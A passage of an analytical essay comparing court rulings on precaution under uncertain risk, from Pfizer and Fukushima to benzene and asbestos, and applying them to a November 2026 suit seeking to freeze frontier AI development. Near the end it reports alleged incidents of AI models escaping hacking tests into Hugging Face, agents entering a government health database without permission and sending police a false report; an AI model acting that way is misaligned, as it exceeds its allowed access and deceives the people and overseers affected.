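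The Council had to obtain the most thorough scientific assessment it could in the circumstances. Pfizer then had to show that the Council had made a manifest error, which is much harder than showing that the evidence was incomplete. The judges left the EU's institutions to decide how much risk the public should have to accept.

A European ban on releasing a model without safeguards against biological misuse would probably survive this test, because trials have found that models help novices with planning and computer-based biology. It is harder to predict how judges would treat a measure aimed only at preventing human extinction, because *Pfizer* doesn't settle how much testing a theory needs.

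### The tsunami warning at Fukushima

In Japan, an operator and its regulator put off acting on a disputed warning until the disaster came. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, owned by Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), stood on the Pacific coast about 10 metres above the local sea-level reference. The main figures in the dispute, measured from that reference, were these:

| Date | Figure | Height |
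|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Tsunami assumed in the original design | 3.1 m |
| Early 2002 | TEPCO's revised estimate of the highest tsunami | 5.7 m |
| March 2008 | Calculation based on the government's earthquake assessment | Up to 15.7 m |
| 11 March 2011 | Flooding around reactors 1 to 4 | About 11.5 to 15.5 m |

On 31 July 2002 the Japanese government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published a long-term assessment of the Japan Trench, where one plate of the Earth's crust slides beneath another. The Headquarters warned that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could occur anywhere along the trench from northern Honshu to the Boso peninsula, near Tokyo, and cause a large tsunami. It estimated the chance of such an earthquake within 30 years at about 20% for the whole zone and about 6% for any particular stretch.

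The zone included the sea off Fukushima, where no such earthquake was on record. The assessment relied on three earthquakes elsewhere along the trench, in 1611, 1677 and 1896, and some seismologists doubted that the southern part of the trench behaved like the northern part. In 2003 the Headquarters rated its confidence in its estimates of location and probability as C, on a scale from A to D. The nuclear regulator had asked TEPCO in August 2002 to calculate what such an earthquake would do at Fukushima, but TEPCO resisted and the regulator dropped the request.

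TEPCO made the calculation only in 2008, while checking the plant against new earthquake guidelines. A subsidiary applied a model of the 1896 earthquake to the sea off Fukushima and calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site. In June, TEPCO's engineers presented the result to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of its nuclear division. A sea wall would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years to build.

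On 31 July 2008 Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study which earthquakes TEPCO should plan for. TEPCO intended to build whatever defences the study supported, but in the meantime it did not protect the reactors against a 15.7-metre wave. It told the regulator about that figure on 7 March 2011.

Four days later, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami over the site. The water knocked out most of the emergency generators and the equipment that distributed their power. Three reactors melted down, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

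### The rulings of 2022 and 2025

Japanese judges have disagreed about whether the 2002 assessment was reliable enough to require action:

| Date | Court and claim | Result | View of the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June 2022 | Supreme Court, claims by evacuees against the state | State not liable, by three votes to one | The majority did not decide |
| 13 July 2022 | Tokyo District Court, shareholders' claim against former executives | Four executives to pay TEPCO about 13.3 trillion yen | Reliable enough to require protective measures |
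| 5 March 2025 | Supreme Court, prosecution of Muto and another former executive | Acquittals upheld | Did not let them foresee a realistic possibility of a tsunami above 10 m |
| 6 June 2025 | Tokyo High Court, appeal in the shareholders' case | Order to pay overturned | Not strong enough to require a shutdown |

In the evacuees' case, the majority reasoned that a regulator who believed the assessment would have ordered a sea wall designed for the tsunami in the 2008 calculation. The real earthquake was much larger, and its tsunami flooded the site from the east as well as the southeast. The majority concluded that the wall would probably not have prevented the accident, so the state's failure to order one had not caused it. Justice Mamoru Miura dissented. He thought the assessment was sound enough to act on, and that the regulator should also have required TEPCO to make important buildings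 watertight.

The prosecution accused the executives of causing 44 deaths, mostly of hospital patients who died during or after the evacuation. It had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. The courts focused on whether the executives should have shut the plant down, since other measures might not have been ready by March 2011. Shutting down a power station that supplied a large region was a drastic step, and the judges wanted a warning reliable enough to justify it.

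The shareholders' case is the clearest evidence that whether a warning is sufficient depends on the measure it has to justify. Both courts considered the same assessment and calculation, with the same uncertainty about the tsunami. The district court found the warning sufficient to require the executives to order watertight doors and similar protection, which TEPCO could have finished in time. The high court considered a shutdown, which was much more expensive, and found the warning insufficient.

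### Why the inquiries condemned what the courts excused

Japan's parliament set up an independent commission on the Fukushima accident, and the commission reported in July 2012. Its chairman called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have foreseen and prevented. The commission blamed TEPCO and the regulators for failing to prepare even though they had known for years that a tsunami could cut off all the plant's power.

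An inquiry can criticise a whole system of preparation without proving that one named person could have foreseen the tsunami, or that one missing measure would have stopped it. The commission could therefore consider the regulator's closeness to the industry, the position of the emergency equipment and the lack of plans for a long power failure. The executives' acquittals mean only that the prosecution did not prove a particular crime, so they do not show that TEPCO's preparations were adequate.

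Hindsight can make the 2008 calculation look better than it was. Its figure of 15.7 metres almost matches the flooding in 2011, but this is partly a coincidence, because the calculation assumed a much smaller earthquake. Muto also had some reason to want a second opinion on an assessment that its own authors had graded C.

His decision is much harder to defend as a reason for doing nothing in the meantime. TEPCO could have commissioned the study and made its electrical rooms watertight while it waited. At the Tokai nuclear plant, farther down the coast, another operator had raised the wall around its seawater pumps to 6.1 metres after Ibaraki prefecture published a new tsunami estimate. The 2011 tsunami reached about 5.4 metres there. Some water got in through openings that workers had not yet sealed, disabling one pump, but the others kept running and the reactor shut down safely.

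AI developers often face the choice TEPCO faced, between acting on a disputed warning and asking for more research. Anthropic and OpenAI each added biological safeguards in 2025 while the evidence was still unclear, which is roughly what TEPCO failed to do. A developer that only commissions another study leaves the risk unaddressed until the study ends, and AI models change more in that time than nuclear power stations do.

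### The November 2026 suit against AI developers

On 12 November 2026 four American nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models.

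The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice, and a practice is "unlawful" only if it breaks some other law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the nonprofits call unlawful include letting AI improve itself, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying certain advanced systems. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

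Much of the argument uses the companies' own words. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which all four nonprofits filed, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also quotes a 2015 remark by Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that AI would most likely "lead to the end of the world", and cites Anthropic's warning to investors that an AI catastrophe could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover.

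The complaint also alleges that OpenAI took days to discover the July 2026 escape and break-in at Hugging Face, and that AI agents got into an Australian government health database without permission and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

The leaders' statements are good evidence that the companies knew of a serious danger. A company whose chief executive has publicly warned of catastrophe will struggle to dismiss the risk as fanciful. The statements are much weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Amodei's 25% estimate covers any outcome he would describe as going really badly, and Altman spoke years before any current model existed. Neither man has a record of correctly predicting such events, so their forecasts have the same weaknesses as everyone else's. A judge who relied heavily on these warnings would also give other executives a reason to keep quiet.

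The rules from the earlier cases don't bind a California judge in this suit, but each can be used to test a different part of it.

- **Benzene:** The nonprofits could probably show a significant risk from cyberattacks, where they have actual incidents. They would find it harder to show that an AI-assisted epidemic or loss of control poses one. Stevens's permission to use cautious assumptions was for an expert agency, and private plaintiffs may not get the same leeway.
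- **Asbestos:** A freeze on development is close to the most burdensome remedy available. The nonprofits would have to show that audits, better isolation of test systems and limits on release would not be enough.
- **Greenhouse gases:** *Massachusetts v EPA* would help only if a law required some agency to judge the danger and the agency refused.
- **Antibiotics:** The evidence on cyberattacks and biological misuse is more than conjecture. But in *Pfizer* the judges deferred to a political institution that had already decided on a ban, whereas the nonprofits want a judge to make that decision.
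- **Fukushima:** The nonprofits would need a very reliable warning to justify a shutdown, and good reason to think it would prevent the harm. A freeze on five developers would leave their competitors free to continue.

A narrower suit would have better prospects under almost all of these rules. Suppose the nonprofits asked only that OpenAI run its models' hacking tests on computers with no route to the internet. They could point to a specific escape, and the measure would directly block the way the models got out and cost far less than a freeze. The nonprofits would still have to prove that OpenAI broke a law and that the violation cost them money or property.

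### Hazard, remedy and burden

The cases differ in how specific the hazard was, how costly the remedy was and who had to prove what:

| Case | Hazard | Remedy | Who had to show what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | Proven at high doses, doubtful at 10 ppm | Expensive new limit | OSHA, a significant risk | Limit struck down, restored in 1987 |
| Asbestos | Proven | Near-total ban | EPA, that nothing milder would do | Most of the ban overturned |
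| Greenhouse gases | Widely accepted, with uncertain details | A reasoned decision | EPA, a relevant reason for not deciding | Refusal overturned |
| Antibiotics | Plausible, with incomplete evidence | Withdrawal of feed additives | Pfizer, a manifest error by the Council | Ban upheld |
| Fukushima prosecution | Disputed as to place and likelihood | Shutdown of the plant | Prosecutors, guilt beyond reasonable doubt | Acquittals |

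The strength of the evidence about the hazard does not predict the results. EPA lost on asbestos, the best-established danger in the table, while the Council won on an antibiotic that its own advisers did not consider an immediate threat. EPA faced a stricter legal test. It had to justify choosing an extreme remedy over every milder one, while the Council only had to avoid a manifest error.

The benzene and virginiamycin cases are a closer comparison because both involved good evidence that harm was possible but little evidence of how much harm people faced at the time. OSHA lost because American law required it to find a significant risk before regulating. European law left that judgement to the Council, which won. The same evidence about an AI model could therefore support a restriction in the European Union but not in the United States.

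These five cases suggest that uncertainty is likely to help a frontier developer most when the danger is vaguely described, the proposed remedy is a halt, and the critic has to prove everything. It is likely to help least when a critic names a tested weakness and asks the developer to fix it. Five cases are too few to establish a general rule, though, and someone could choose others that fit this pattern less well.
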